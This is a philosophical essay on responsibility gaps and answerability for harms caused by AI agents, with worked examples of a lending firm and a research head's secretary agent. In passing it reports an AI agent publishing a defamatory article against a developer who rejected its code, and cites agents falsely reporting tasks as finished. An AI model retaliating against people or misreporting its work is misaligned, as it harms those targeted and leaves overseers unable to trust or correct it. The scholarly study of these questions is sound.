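David Enoch holds that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but that he can and should *take* responsibility. Enoch and Kiener would want much the same behaviour from him, but they differ about what the parents could complain of if he refused. On Kiener's view, he would be withholding something he already owed them as the person responsible, while on Enoch's, he would be failing to take on a responsibility he should have accepted.

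Kiener's explanation seems more compelling for a death than for a refused loan. A credit director who ignores the applicant's letter treats the applicant badly, but this is much less shocking than a driver shrugging at the parents. If the duty to answer comes from the disrespect that silence would show, the duty should be weaker when the harm is smaller.

### How much control comes back

Shoemaker explicitly denies that the lorry driver is answerable. As Kiener describes Shoemaker's test, a harm reflects a person's judgment if, afterwards, they still endorse their reason for acting or it makes sense for them to change how they make such decisions. The driver had no reason for hitting the child that he could still endorse and, since he was not at fault, he has nothing to change. He also didn't know that a child was about to be in front of the lorry, so he could not have weighed that against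 driving on. If the parents ask why he ran over their child, he seems to be in the same position as the man at the pump, who didn't know that he was poisoning anyone.

Kiener replies by looking at what the person did before the harm. Baum and colleagues refer to the person's "prior opportunity for precaution", which makes that person answerable whether or not they were at fault. The driver had no reasons for hitting the child, but he did have reasons for driving at that speed, for setting out when he did and for trusting his brakes. He can give those reasons to the parents, whose question then becomes something like "What did you do to stop this from happening?"

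I think this reply does bring back a control condition, though a weak one.

A duty to guard against a harm makes sense only if the person who has it could have made the harm less likely. The obligation clause therefore requires some control over the risk, but not over the particular accident.

Suppose the lender's agents would wrongly refuse 800 applicants a month without testing, and 200 with thorough testing. The director controls whether the number is 800 or 200, but not which 200 applicants are still wrongly refused. Skipping the tests would put the director at fault. On Kiener's view, a director who runs them still owes an answer to any of the 200 who ask, despite not being at fault. Levy also bases responsibility on an earlier precaution, but holds people responsible only if they failed to take it. For Kiener, it is enough that they had a duty to take precautions, even if they met it.

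Even under this weak condition, the lender can't satisfy the obligation clause just by giving someone the title of credit director. If that person has no power to test, change or stop the agents, they can do nothing about wrongful refusals, so it is hard to see how they could have a duty to guard against them. It might still be fair to dismiss them, as with Watson's employee at the dance hall.

### Carol, Dan and too many people to ask

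If an AI system had been driving the lorry, the parents would have no single driver to question. Kiener lists the people who might have contributed to such an accident, including software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the vehicle's user. To work out which of them caused it, Kiener uses three versions of a story about Carol, who develops the software for a self-driving car, and Dan, who uses the car. Neither is at fault in any version.

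| How the causes combine | What happens | Who must answer for the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Each is enough by itself | An anomaly in Carol's system and Dan's choice of settings would each have made the car speed up and crash | Carol and Dan |
| One is enough, and the other would have taken over | Dan's settings make the car speed up. If they hadn't, a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have | Dan |
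| Neither is enough without the other | Carol's software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road, and Dan's fuel-efficient tyres grip badly in the wet | Carol and Dan |

When Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash, each must answer in full. Kiener takes this from Michael Zimmerman, who argued that a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. Carol therefore cannot excuse herself by pointing out that Dan also caused the crash. In the version with the backup system, Carol is like Frankfurt's Black, who stood ready to interfere but never did, so she does not have to answer for the crash. This verdict is a little awkward, since the victims' families would surely want to ask why a safety system had a fault that could have caused the same crash. Kiener could say that Carol must answer for the faulty system but not for the crash.

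The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that a person's responsibility is proportionate to their causal contribution, and that the size of the contribution depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol contributes less in the fog, where her software could not have caused the crash alone, than in the first version, where it could. If it means making a difference, she contributes more in the fog, because the crash would not have happened without her software, whereas in the first version Dan's settings would have caused one anyway. Kiener avoids having to choose between these accounts by treating answerability as all or nothing. The size of a contribution can affect how strong someone's duty to answer is, and whom the victims should approach first, but not whether the duty exists.

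For the obligation clause, Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general duty to guard against the risks normally associated with it, and that many also have specific duties because of their roles. For example, testers should try unusual scenarios, and users should stay within the prescribed limits. The general duty is the more questionable assumption. A contractor who spends a week labelling photographs of road signs should label them carefully, but it's less clear that the contractor has a duty to guard against collisions. Without a general duty, fewer people would have to answer for the harm, though in most cases there would probably still be someone.

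Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. In practice, getting answers from everyone responsible is not feasible, but singling out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. If 30 people contributed to each of the lender's 1,000 disputed refusals a month, and each owed a separate reply, they would have to write 30,000 replies. That is three-quarters of the number of reviews the lender bought the agents to avoid, which was 40,000.

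The charge of injustice seems overstated. If Carol owes the victims a full answer, they do her no obvious wrong by asking her and not Dan, just as a creditor may collect a whole debt from one of several people who each owe all of it. Always making the same person answer would be unfair, but a company could compensate that person with time and pay. Victims could also have sensible grounds for choosing someone, such as who knows most about the decision or who can change the system.

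Someone who believes in responsibility gaps may object that nobody in these stories is to blame, so a gap in blameworthiness remains. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and missing, and that once people reliably answer for harm, it's unclear why anyone would need blame too. Blame would still be appropriate if the answers revealed a fault. Kiener may be right about blame, but Da Silva also counts compensation among the widely accepted functions of responsibility, and answering for harm does not compensate someone who has lost a business.

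### Volunteering to answer

Someone who volunteers to answer for the harm could solve the problem of whom to ask. As Da Silva notes, Kiener suggested in 2022 that some responsibility gaps could be addressed by people who *take* responsibility. On this proposal, a suitable person can become answerable for harm caused by an AI system just by declaring that they are, before or after the harm occurs, much as people can give consent by saying so.

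Blame implies fault, which is a problem for Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check", under which a commander accepts blame and punishment in advance. A declaration can't make blame fitting if the commander was not at fault, and it isn't needed if the commander was. But a commander can take on a duty to reply by declaring it, just as people take on duties by making promises. The people harmed then have someone who owes them an answer, and they can decide whether to insist on it.

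Kiener allows only people involved in developing or using the system to volunteer, because the applicant would find it baffling or even insulting if a stranger with no connection to the lender announced that they would answer for the refusal. Volunteering is usually optional, although Kiener thinks it can sometimes be obligatory, and an employer could make it a condition of a job. The declaration creates only a duty to answer, not a duty to pay.

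A more basic objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. By 2024, Kiener had replied that if strict answerability exists, the volunteer was already answerable, along with many others. The declaration permits people to direct their questions to the volunteer, who then can't complain of being singled out. Kiener has since compared volunteering to a state's waiver of its immunity from foreign courts. The state allows a claim to proceed without admitting that the claim is correct, and someone who volunteers to answer likewise need not admit fault.

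This reply makes the proposal easier to accept but less powerful. If the volunteer has to be answerable already, a declaration can help people choose among those who owe an answer, but it can't make someone answerable when nobody is. To do that, Kiener would need the stronger claim from 2022, and the objection would apply again.

### The baker's application

Suppose the refused applicant is a baker who earns 9,000 dollars a quarter, or 3,000 a month. The repayments would be 900 a month, or 30 percent of the baker's income, well within the lender's limit of 40 percent. But the agents mistake the 9,000 dollars for the baker's annual income. That would be 750 a month, less than the repayments, so they refuse.

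The mistake has several human causes. A designer at the lender had removed the form's box for how often applicants were paid, because it confused people. An engineer at the agents' supplier had set them to treat any unlabelled income as annual, which it nearly always was. Either choice would have been harmless without the other, as in the story about the fog. The director approved the policy and deployed the agents after tests on old applications showed no problem. On Kiener's view, if all three had a duty to guard against wrongful refusals and took reasonable care, they must all answer to the baker.

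The designer can explain why the box was removed, the engineer can explain the assumption about annual income, and the director can explain why the lender thought it safe to let the agents decide alone. None of them can say why they thought the baker couldn't afford the loan, because none of them thought so. The baker doesn't know that the designer and the engineer exist, so will write to the lender. It would help if the director volunteered to answer and collected the other two explanations.

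However, the obligation clause covers only harms the lender had a duty to guard against. The lender has a duty to guard against wrongful refusals, but presumably not correct ones. The baker can't tell from the letter whether the refusal was correct. If applicants had to show that a refusal was wrong before they could ask about it, the right to ask would be nearly useless, so the lender would have to answer everyone who asks, or at least everyone with some ground for suspicion. If the refusal turns out to be correct, the director can defend the policy behind it.

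Now suppose that AI systems also did the work of the designer and the engineer. One system redesigned the form, another wrote the software that reads incomes, and a third ran the tests. The people left are the director, the executives who chose to run the lender this way, and whoever at the supplier decided to release the systems. If there are five of them instead of 30, the 1,000 disputed refusals require at most 5,000 replies instead of 30,000. But these people also know less, and nobody remembers why the box disappeared from the form. The director can still explain why the lender relied on AI, what checks it required and what it did when complaints arrived, and could look for records of the systems' reasons.

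The causation clause is harder to apply if the director took over after all this was in place and only left the agents running. Kiener sets aside responsibility for omissions, but mentions that without a causation requirement, people with relevant duties could be answerable even if they were outside the causal chain. Dropping the requirement seems more sensible in the lender's case. The new director has the authority to test or stop the agents, and it would be strange if the baker's claim to an answer depended on whether the director arrived before or after the launch.

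The AI agent that trades stocks with no identifiable owner is a harder case. Somebody presumably released it, and if they had a duty to guard against the losses it caused, they satisfy both clauses. The people who lost money would then have standing to demand an answer from that person but no way to find them.

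## Whether setting an AI's instructions is control under another name

Kiener's account still requires some control over the risk of harm, so it may only have moved control from the decision back to the instructions behind it. Baum and colleagues offer a good test of this. They set out what a person should do before and after an AI agent acts, and argue that a person in this position must answer for harm the agent causes, even if they are not at fault.

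### The secretary agent

The main example is the head of a research group who hands her professional correspondence to an AI agent. It sorts her messages, drafts replies, schedules some meetings and declines others, handling dozens of items an hour. The agent would save her little work if she approved each item, but if she only checked overall patterns occasionally, she would discover many problems after they had caused harm.

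Over one week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a full slot. But most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked the time. The head regards mentoring as a central part of her job and would reject this pattern if she saw it. The agent also sends an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asks for it, which seems harmless until it has done the same for half a dozen people.

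Baum and colleagues explain both failures with a distinction that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio introduced in their work on meaningful human control. A *proximal* reason bears on one immediate action, like the reason to decline a meeting that clashes with another. A *distal* reason, such as a plan, a value or a commitment that comes with a role, bears on many actions over a longer time. A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way perfectly without following its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues present their proposal as a way for AI agents to meet the tracking condition for distal reasons. The secretary agent would meet it if a change in the head's commitments led to a matching change in the agent's actions.

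A human secretary would learn many of these commitments by working in the group, and the head could check in conversation whether the secretary understood them. She can't rely on either with an AI agent, so she has to write her reasons down. Baum and colleagues call the result a *normative agenda*. It sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a matter back to her.

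Nobody could write such a document perfectly at the first attempt, so the head writes an agenda, lets the agent act, inspects the record, revises the agenda, and repeats the cycle. From the first week's record, she might learn that she cares more about students' requests than her agenda suggests. She might also find a conflict she had never had to settle, such as a student who needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report.

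The cycle draws on Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes if necessary, and learns for next time. When an agent acts dozens of times an hour, monitoring and intervening are impractical except in cases the agenda singles out, so the supervisor has to do most of the work before and after the agent acts.

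### From three demands to a duty to answer

Baum and colleagues require three things of any system meant to support this cycle. *Articulability* means the agenda can state reasons, including which ones give way to others and when, instead of only a list of rules or a score to maximize. *Inspectability* means the head can compare the record with the agenda and see patterns across many actions. A system that produced a million justifications would fail this requirement if no human could read them. *Modifiability* means the head's revisions reach the agent reliably and soon, without retraining it each time.

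They then argue that each demand determines part of what the head is responsible for. The agenda consists of reasons, so other people can ask her to justify them. The neglected student and the collaborator with the leaked manuscript have standing to ask because the record is open to people whose interests the agenda should protect. She can revise the agenda in every cycle, so she always has an opportunity to take precautions and therefore owes an answer even when she did nothing wrong. This is Kiener's strict moral answerability, applied to someone who supervises an agent.

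The last step is weaker than the others. The head's power to revise the agenda shows that she could guard against harm, but it doesn't explain why she owes anyone an answer when she has used that power well. To explain that, Baum and colleagues still need Kiener's argument about the lorry driver. They also accept that the student is entitled to an answer even if the head cannot reconstruct what the agent weighed, so she still owes one when the system fails the demand for inspectability. The three demands seem to be conditions for giving a good answer more than for owing one.

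### Sound agendas, careless people and faulty systems

Suppose the head wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the record conscientiously, but a confidential draft leaked through a kind of exchange she had never seen. Nobody should blame her, but on this account she must still answer for the leak, and she can use the agenda, the record and her revisions to do so.

If she never mentioned confidentiality in the agenda, or never read the records, the ordinary rules of negligence apply. She must answer for what she did, and others may blame her if she can neither justify nor excuse it.

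In a similar real case, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the software library Matplotlib and had rejected the agent's code. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February 2026. Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the agent's instructions, which told it to have strong opinions and included the line "Don't stand down". According to the operator, nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, and nobody read the article before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

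Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction. If so, the operator had written an agenda of sorts but barely checked the results. The instructions also invited the agent to rewrite them, and the operator could not say when some of the most combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh got an explanation, but it came from an anonymous person and left out why the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

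In the remaining case, the system itself fails. For example, the head's agenda forbids sending out unpublished manuscripts, but the agent sends one anyway. Baum and colleagues then hold the provider answerable, because the provider was responsible for building a system that follows its agenda. They cite a test of deployed agents that recorded eleven kinds of failure, including falsely reporting that tasks were finished. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and current systems can't support it, people should delay deploying such agents.

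The head may have to answer alongside the provider, and each would owe a full answer. But it isn't obvious what she would be answering for. If the agent ignored her agenda, writing it gave her no control over what happened. She did control whether to use the agent, and the collaborator can ask why she trusted it with the manuscript.

### Giving up control of decisions and keeping control of policy

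Baum and colleagues write that delegating this much work is "precisely the renunciation of such control", meaning control over the particular message or refusal that did the harm. A theory that required such control would guarantee a responsibility gap, which suggests that answerability replaces control. But they also describe their task as closing a *control gap*, and the agenda as a way to achieve meaningful human control. This suggests that answerability depends on control.

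These descriptions are compatible because they concern control over different things. The head gives up control over individual messages but keeps control over the policy behind them. She may also gain control over the results. *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) discusses Ezio Di Nucci's claim that people who want more control over traffic safety should hand the driving to software, because it drives better than they do.

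Van de Poel and Sand also describe what control over policy involves, starting from Robert Goodin's account of what it takes to *see to it* that something happens. You must satisfy yourself that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process is still working, and change or replace it if it isn't. The research head does almost exactly this with her agenda, but she can do all of it and still fail to prevent a leak.

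A person can reasonably be asked to account for something they didn't control. If you suddenly slap someone during a conversation, they can reasonably ask why, and you might explain that you have a condition that causes seizures. Van de Poel and Sand think this would show you were not to blame, but the question was still appropriate because the other person had reasonable grounds to suspect that you were in control. On the same basis, an applicant could question a credit director who has no power over the lender's agents. The director could truthfully say, "I can't change or stop them," but would have no policy to defend, and the applicant would have to find whoever has that power.

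Other proposals also reintroduce control. After the Matplotlib case, Undark (2026) published an argument for an "answerability chain" leading from an agent's action to the person who authorized it. The chain should establish, among other things, who could have prevented the action. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes allocating responsibility partly by "prerequisite control" and partly by who expected to benefit. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further and propose addressing all four of the gaps they identify by designing for meaningful human control.

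So answerability, in the sense that matters to the refused applicant, seems to presuppose control over policy, but that doesn't make it control under another name. Philosophers who require control for responsibility already count control exercised in advance. A drunk driver who can't steer is responsible for the crash because he could have chosen not to drive. By the same reasoning, a control theorist can hold the research head responsible if she was careless about her agenda. The disagreement is about cases where she was careful. She has the same control on both views, but only Baum and colleagues hold that she still owes the people harmed an answer.

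### The case for worrying about control instead

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that responsibility gaps don't exist. In their view, some harms are nobody's fault, and where blame is appropriate, it belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who made the machine's conduct possible. They think the whole debate has focused on these gaps when the real problem is that a machine may be too dangerous.

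Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, extend this argument to organizations. They say that an agent has a control gap when its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them. Their practical test for a gap is whether the agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. By this test, a drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without hitting anyone, but a sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes does not. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, since we forgive some human weaknesses that a machine need not have.

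Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a control gap: make the agent capable of moral control, give people meaningful control over it, add safety barriers, or restrict where and how it operates. Their list doesn't include appointing someone to answer for the agent. The philosopher Christian List has proposed allowing autonomous machines in high-stakes settings only if the machines, or at least their legal representatives, can bear responsibility for what the machines do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that even if naming a representative solved the problem of assigning responsibility, the control gap would remain.

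This objection is strong. Suppose two lenders use the same agents. One skips the tests, wrongly refuses 800 people a month, and gives each a prompt and honest answer. The other tests thoroughly, wrongly refuses 200, and never replies. Most applicants would be wise to choose the second lender. Answering could even make matters worse if a regulator accepted it as a substitute for testing. Baum and colleagues concede that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control when people produce them only for show.

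Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap, which they define as a case where blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed, is incoherent. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to assign it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. Even if this argument works for blame, it doesn't easily extend to answers. A lender that destroyed the baker's file may be unable to explain the refusal, but it could still owe the baker an explanation, just as a bankrupt person can owe money they can't pay.

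Veluwenkamp and Hindriks don't discuss the secretary agent, but their test of acceptable risk can be applied to it.

| What happened | Who must answer, according to Baum and colleagues | Is there a control gap by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's test? |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda and inspections were sound, but a draft leaked | The research head | No, if the remaining risk was acceptable |
| The head was careless about the agenda or the records | The research head, who may also be to blame | Yes, if this made the risk unacceptable |
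| The agent disregarded a sound agenda | The provider, and possibly the head too | Yes, unless such failures are rare enough to be acceptable |

A defender of answerability can reply that answers help people improve the policy. Suppose that 50 of the lender's 200 wrongful refusals each month come from a single mistake, reading quarterly income as annual income, and that the director has time to study 100 files. If the director picks them at random from the 16,000 refusals, the chance of finding at least one with this mistake is about 27 percent, or 1 − (1 − 50/16,000)<sup>100</sup>. If the director instead studies the files of 100 people who demand an answer, and ten of them are typical of the wrongly refused, the chance rises to about 94 percent, or 1 − (3/4)<sup>10</sup>. Correcting the mistake would spare about 50 applicants a month from wrongful refusal, including people who would never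 have complained.

This works only if the people harmed suspect something went wrong. A student who can't get a meeting may assume the head of the group is busy. Anyone who replies this way also concedes much of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's position by valuing answers as a means of improving control.

A better reply starts from the harms that remain even when control is good. Two hundred wrongful refusals are half a percent of the lender's 40,000 decisions. If that is an acceptable risk, there is no control gap, but 200 people still don't know why they were refused. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that, whether or not responsibility gaps are real, victims of AI can suffer a second, "hermeneutic" harm when they can't make sense of what happened to them. Making the agents safer would put fewer people in this position, but wouldn't help those who are still in it.

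Someone also has to decide that half a percent is acceptable. The applicants bear the risk and can reasonably ask why the lender settled on that figure, what it would have cost to halve it, and whether some groups bear more of the risk than others. Narrowing the control gap to an agreed standard doesn't answer these questions, because they are about the standard itself.

### What an AI-run organization adds

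Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They leave out agents that negotiate with each other, oversight shared by several people, and supervision by an institution. An AI-run organization is likely to have all three. Baum and colleagues suggest that extending the account would involve "distributed agendas, layered inspection, federated responsibility", but they don't develop the idea.

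When agents interact, each can follow its own agenda and still contribute to a harm. In the version of the baker's case where AI did most of the work, one system removed a box from the form to make it clearer, and another treated unlabelled incomes as annual. Someone who inspected either system alone might have found nothing wrong. An extension to interacting agents would need an agenda for what the systems pass to each other, a record that follows an application through all of them, and someone with authority to change both systems.

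Several supervisors may also want different things from the same agent. The credit director might want accurate decisions, the head of sales might want quick ones, and the compliance officer might want few defaults. If the agent refuses the baker because it puts speed first, the director can't sincerely defend a priority that came from the head of sales. The lender would need to decide in advance who settles such conflicts, and that person should explain the result.

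An institution raises a more basic problem about whose reasons the agents are following. Veluwenkamp has pointed out that we can't tell who is responsible for a system from the fact that it tracks reasons that apply to everyone, such as the reason to prevent suffering. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to someone because of that person's role. The research head has a reason to make time for these particular students because she supervises them. But the reason to lend responsibly might belong to the company and to none of its officers. Extending the account to institutions would require either assigning each reason to an office that somebody holds or showing that the company itself can hold reasons and defend them.

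AI systems might also write the agendas, inspect the records and make the revisions. If they did all of this alone, the director would lose the control over policy that answerability seems to depend on. At a minimum, some person would have to approve changes to the agenda, understand them well enough to defend them, and be able to stop the agents. This would be feasible if changes were rare. A director who spent all 160 working hours in a month on 500 proposed revisions would have about 19 minutes for each. With 5,000, the director would have less than two minutes and would probably approve policies as automatically as someone with 14 seconds per file approves loans.

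## Whether an AI system or a company can itself be the one that answers

If the credit director is too busy to understand what the agents did, the lender could let the agents write to applicants. The agents already have the files, and each letter would cost almost nothing. The lender could also reply in its own name, as companies usually do, without any particular person answering for the letter. Applicants would get a reply either way, but it is unclear whether an AI system can owe anyone a reply, or whether a company can owe one except through the people who work there.

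### Devices that reply when asked

Tigard uses the term *technological answerability* for a device's capacity to recognize human demands for answers and respond to them. In one example, an elderly woman notices her lights dimming and asks her robotic assistant why. It replies that she sleeps better when night-time conditions start at 19:00. In another, a music app plays an unfamiliar band and the listener asks why. The app might reply that the listener seemed to like similar music, or that the record label had paid to reach listeners like this one.

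These answers are much simpler than technical explanations. If you ask a friend why they always chew with their mouth open, "Because I need to breathe while eating" is accurate but unhelpful, and "Sorry, I have a cold" is a better answer. Tigard therefore counts excuses, justifications and plain acknowledgments as answers, and thinks some devices could learn which kind a particular user wants.

Tigard also argues for questioning the device itself instead of the human proxy Coeckelbergh recommends. Michael McKenna describes holding someone responsible as a kind of conversation. One person acts, the person affected challenges them, and the first person gives an account of what they did. If a proxy gives the account, the person affected never gets to talk to whoever acted.

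However, Tigard concedes that machines are not moral agents and don't have reasons in the way humans do. He does not claim that people should hold machines responsible, and he warns that devices built to give satisfying answers may deceive their users. His proposal therefore provides answers that no one is obliged to give. If the robotic assistant doesn't answer, it is faulty, but it hasn't wronged the woman who asked.

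The music app also shows how a satisfying answer can mislead. Both replies might be true, but the company that sells the app would presumably prefer to give the listener the one about taste. The lender has a similar incentive, because applicants are likely to write back less often if they are told "Your income was too low" than if they are told "We never tested the system on people who are paid quarterly." Someone has to decide what the system discloses, and users can reasonably ask that person to defend the decision.

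### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's stated reasons don't count as reasons until a person adopts them. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it and accepting what follows from it. Someone who claims that an object is made entirely of copper must also accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, hasn't grasped what those words commit them to.

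Brandom contrasts speakers with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as they could from a light sensor. But the parrot hasn't claimed anything, and there would be no point in asking it to defend its view.

Sparrow and Flenady's argument has two premises:

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which the speaker is responsible.
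2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.

It follows that machines cannot assert anything. An AI system's output can justify a belief or an action only if a person *vouches* for it. Sparrow and Flenady think people rarely notice this because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for the machine already.

Whoever vouches for an output takes on the duty to defend it. "The machine said so" might excuse that person for being wrong, but it doesn't justify the claim. They may not need to know how the machine works if they have watched it perform reliably and their peers trust their judgment. But it would be unfair to make someone vouch for outputs they can't check, just as it would be unfair to blame the commanding officer in Sparrow's example for an aircraft's choice of target.

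On this view, if the agents write to an applicant that the repayments would exceed 40 percent of their income, that statement is something like a thermometer reading. It becomes a reason the applicant can dispute once the director, or someone else at the lender, is prepared to defend it.

After reading the file, the director could defend the claim that the repayments are too high, which would justify upholding the refusal now. To explain the original refusal, they would also have to vouch that the agents refused *because* the repayments were too high. That is a claim about what happened inside the agents, and the reasons AI systems give do not always match what produced their decisions.

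Sparrow and Flenady slightly overstate their case when they write that machine "assertions" on their own provide no reason for belief. By Brandom's own account, a reliable squawk is good evidence. If the agents' letters were usually accurate, an applicant would be sensible to act on one even if nobody had vouched for it, though the applicant would have nobody to argue with.

### Testing the premise about machines

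The second premise is more doubtful than the first. Sparrow and Flenady describe it as a near consensus and quote several philosophers who accept it but disagree about why it is true. One holds that computers have no mental states, and another that algorithms are only tools. Two others report a majority view about *present-day* robots and AI agents, which leaves open whether later machines could be responsible.

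Sparrow and Flenady draw their explanation from Wittgenstein. We distinguish remorse from irritation at the consequences partly by looking at people's faces and listening to their voices. We couldn't make that distinction with something that looks like a filing cabinet, so calling it remorseful would mean nothing. Nor could we tell whether we had succeeded in punishing it. They acknowledge that this explanation is controversial but say their argument works with any other reason for accepting the premise.

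Sparrow and Flenady's explanation would seem to exclude companies too. A company has no face, but people treat its warranties as claims it must stand behind. They could reply that the company's officers vouch for the warranties, in which case companies never assert anything on their own.

Remorse also seems a lot to require of someone who makes an ordinary factual claim. By Brandom's standard, a speaker should be ready to defend the claim, withdraw it if it is wrong, and act consistently with it. Sparrow and Flenady point out that ChatGPT could report that red things are not green but could not stop at a red light. That contrast applies less well to AI systems that act. A self-driving car stops at red lights, and the lender's agents approve or refuse loans based on the incomes they record. If the baker sent them a bank statement, they could withdraw the wrong figure, recalculate and approve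 the loan.

A defender of the premise could say that the agents would treat the bank statement as one more input, while a person would recognize that the baker was entitled to challenge them. That may be the right distinction. But if a system behaves exactly as a person who recognized this would, watching it for longer won't reveal whether it recognizes this too. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't make moral judgments and respond to them, though he doesn't claim that any existing system can.

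Even if the agents were moral agents, they might not be able to answer for the lender. A human call-centre worker is a moral agent who can assert and defend many things, but has no authority to revise the lending policy or explain why the lender adopted it.

### Vulnerability to the people harmed

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think that the usual worries about knowledge and control distract from what is missing. People often don't know why they did something, and the reasons they offer afterwards may be invented. Stereotypes, hunger and fatigue can influence their decisions without their noticing, although researchers dispute how well some of these findings replicate. If gaps in knowledge and control removed responsibility, people would be responsible for very little.

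Vallor and Vierkant follow Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that holding people responsible is justified by its effect on their later behavior. On this view, responsible agency is a skill rather than a fixed trait, and people maintain it partly through other people's reactions. Someone who harms another person risks shame, guilt and exclusion, and the wish to avoid these teaches them to take more care. Vallor and Vierkant argue that AI systems create a *vulnerability gap*, because the people harmed are vulnerable to the system but nothing in the system is vulnerable to them in the way this learning requires.

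They compare two misdiagnoses that each leave a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a clinician makes the mistake and, even in hindsight, has no idea why. She and the patient both still know that she is the one who must answer for it. The patient's pain and sense of betrayal may also make her check her guesses with a colleague more often.

In the second case, the patient uploads test results to an autonomous system, which returns the wrong diagnosis. A medical professional on a team with engineers and data scientists evaluates the system by checking samples of its output. None of them has met the patient. The patient doesn't know whom to ask, and the evaluator may not see why she should answer rather than the person who built the model.

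Vallor and Vierkant then change the second case so that the evaluator also invented and built the system and is the only person deploying it. She may be just as unsure why it gave that diagnosis, but now she is clearly the person who must answer. They conclude that the gap comes from the number of people involved rather than from a lack of knowledge or control.

But the inventor, unlike the evaluator, can also redesign the system or withdraw it. Two imagined cases separate this difference from the number of people involved. In the first, an evaluator works alone on a system whose supplier has closed down, and she can neither change it nor switch it off. She can offer the patient little beyond sympathy. In the second, the head of a team of 30 can withdraw the system at any time, so the patient has an obvious person to ask. Power over the system seems to matter more than the number of people,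 which fits the earlier conclusion that answerability depends on control over policy.

Vallor and Vierkant's example of an airline desk agent supports the same conclusion. A decade earlier, they write, the agent could have phoned the operations department and argued for a stranded passenger. Now the agent can often do little more than direct the passenger to an app, and has become "no more than an organic display screen". The agent is still vulnerable to the passenger's anger, but that anger can't improve decisions the agent had no part in.

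Humans spread across a large system can therefore be as hard to reach as the machine, because complaints don't get to the people who could use them. At the lender, a support worker might apologize sincerely to the baker while the designer who removed the box from the form never learns that the baker exists. Hiring more support workers would not change this. AI can make the problem worse by taking over parts of jobs, so that each remaining person understands and decides less of the whole. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* adds that people make sense of a harm partly by adjusting their anger as they learn about the motives and character of whoever caused it. The baker can't do that without learning who was involved.

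However, I doubt that vulnerability determines who owes an answer, because a clinician who felt no shame would still owe the disabled patient one. Vulnerability does help explain why the patient would want the answer from someone who can be moved by it. Vallor and Vierkant accept that other methods might make people comply with moral norms, but they think these exchanges also build trust and help people understand themselves.

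### When the company has a reason that nobody in it has

If too many people are involved in a decision for any of them to answer for it, the company could answer for them all. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI always reduces to either the problem of many hands or the question of whether a collective can be a responsible agent.

Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that some organized groups are fit to be held responsible, using the 1987 ferry disaster as an example. List adapts Pettit's conditions as follows:

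- *Moral agency*: the group can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- *Knowledge*: it has the information it needs to make those judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- *Control*: it has the control needed to choose between its options.

These conditions are close to the traditional ones for individuals, but a company may satisfy them when no individual in it does. In the baker's case, the designer controlled the form and the director controlled the launch. The lender controlled both, and could also have demanded changes from the supplier whose engineer determined how the agents read incomes.

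Pettit calls a group *conversable* if people can challenge it with moral reasons and expect it to respond to them. List thinks well-organized companies achieve this through things like compliance departments and ethics committees.

A company can also hold a judgment that none of its members holds. Suppose that before the lender bought the agents, it had a committee of three. Its rule was to refuse a loan only if the applicant had an unstable income, a risky business and weak security. The committee settled each point by majority vote.

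| | Unstable income? | Risky business? | Weak security? | Refuse the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The committee refuses a loan that all three members would have granted. If the applicant asked them why, each could truthfully reply, "I would have lent you the money." The committee still has a reason for refusing, because it found all three problems. List cites formal results showing that a group can't in general keep its judgments consistent if its view on each question depends only on what its members think about that question.

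Ana, Ben and Chloe might still have to answer for using this voting procedure. List allows that people can be responsible for what a group does if they carried out the act, authorized it or designed the organization. But he denies that their individual responsibility must add up to as much as we would assign to a single person who had done the same thing.

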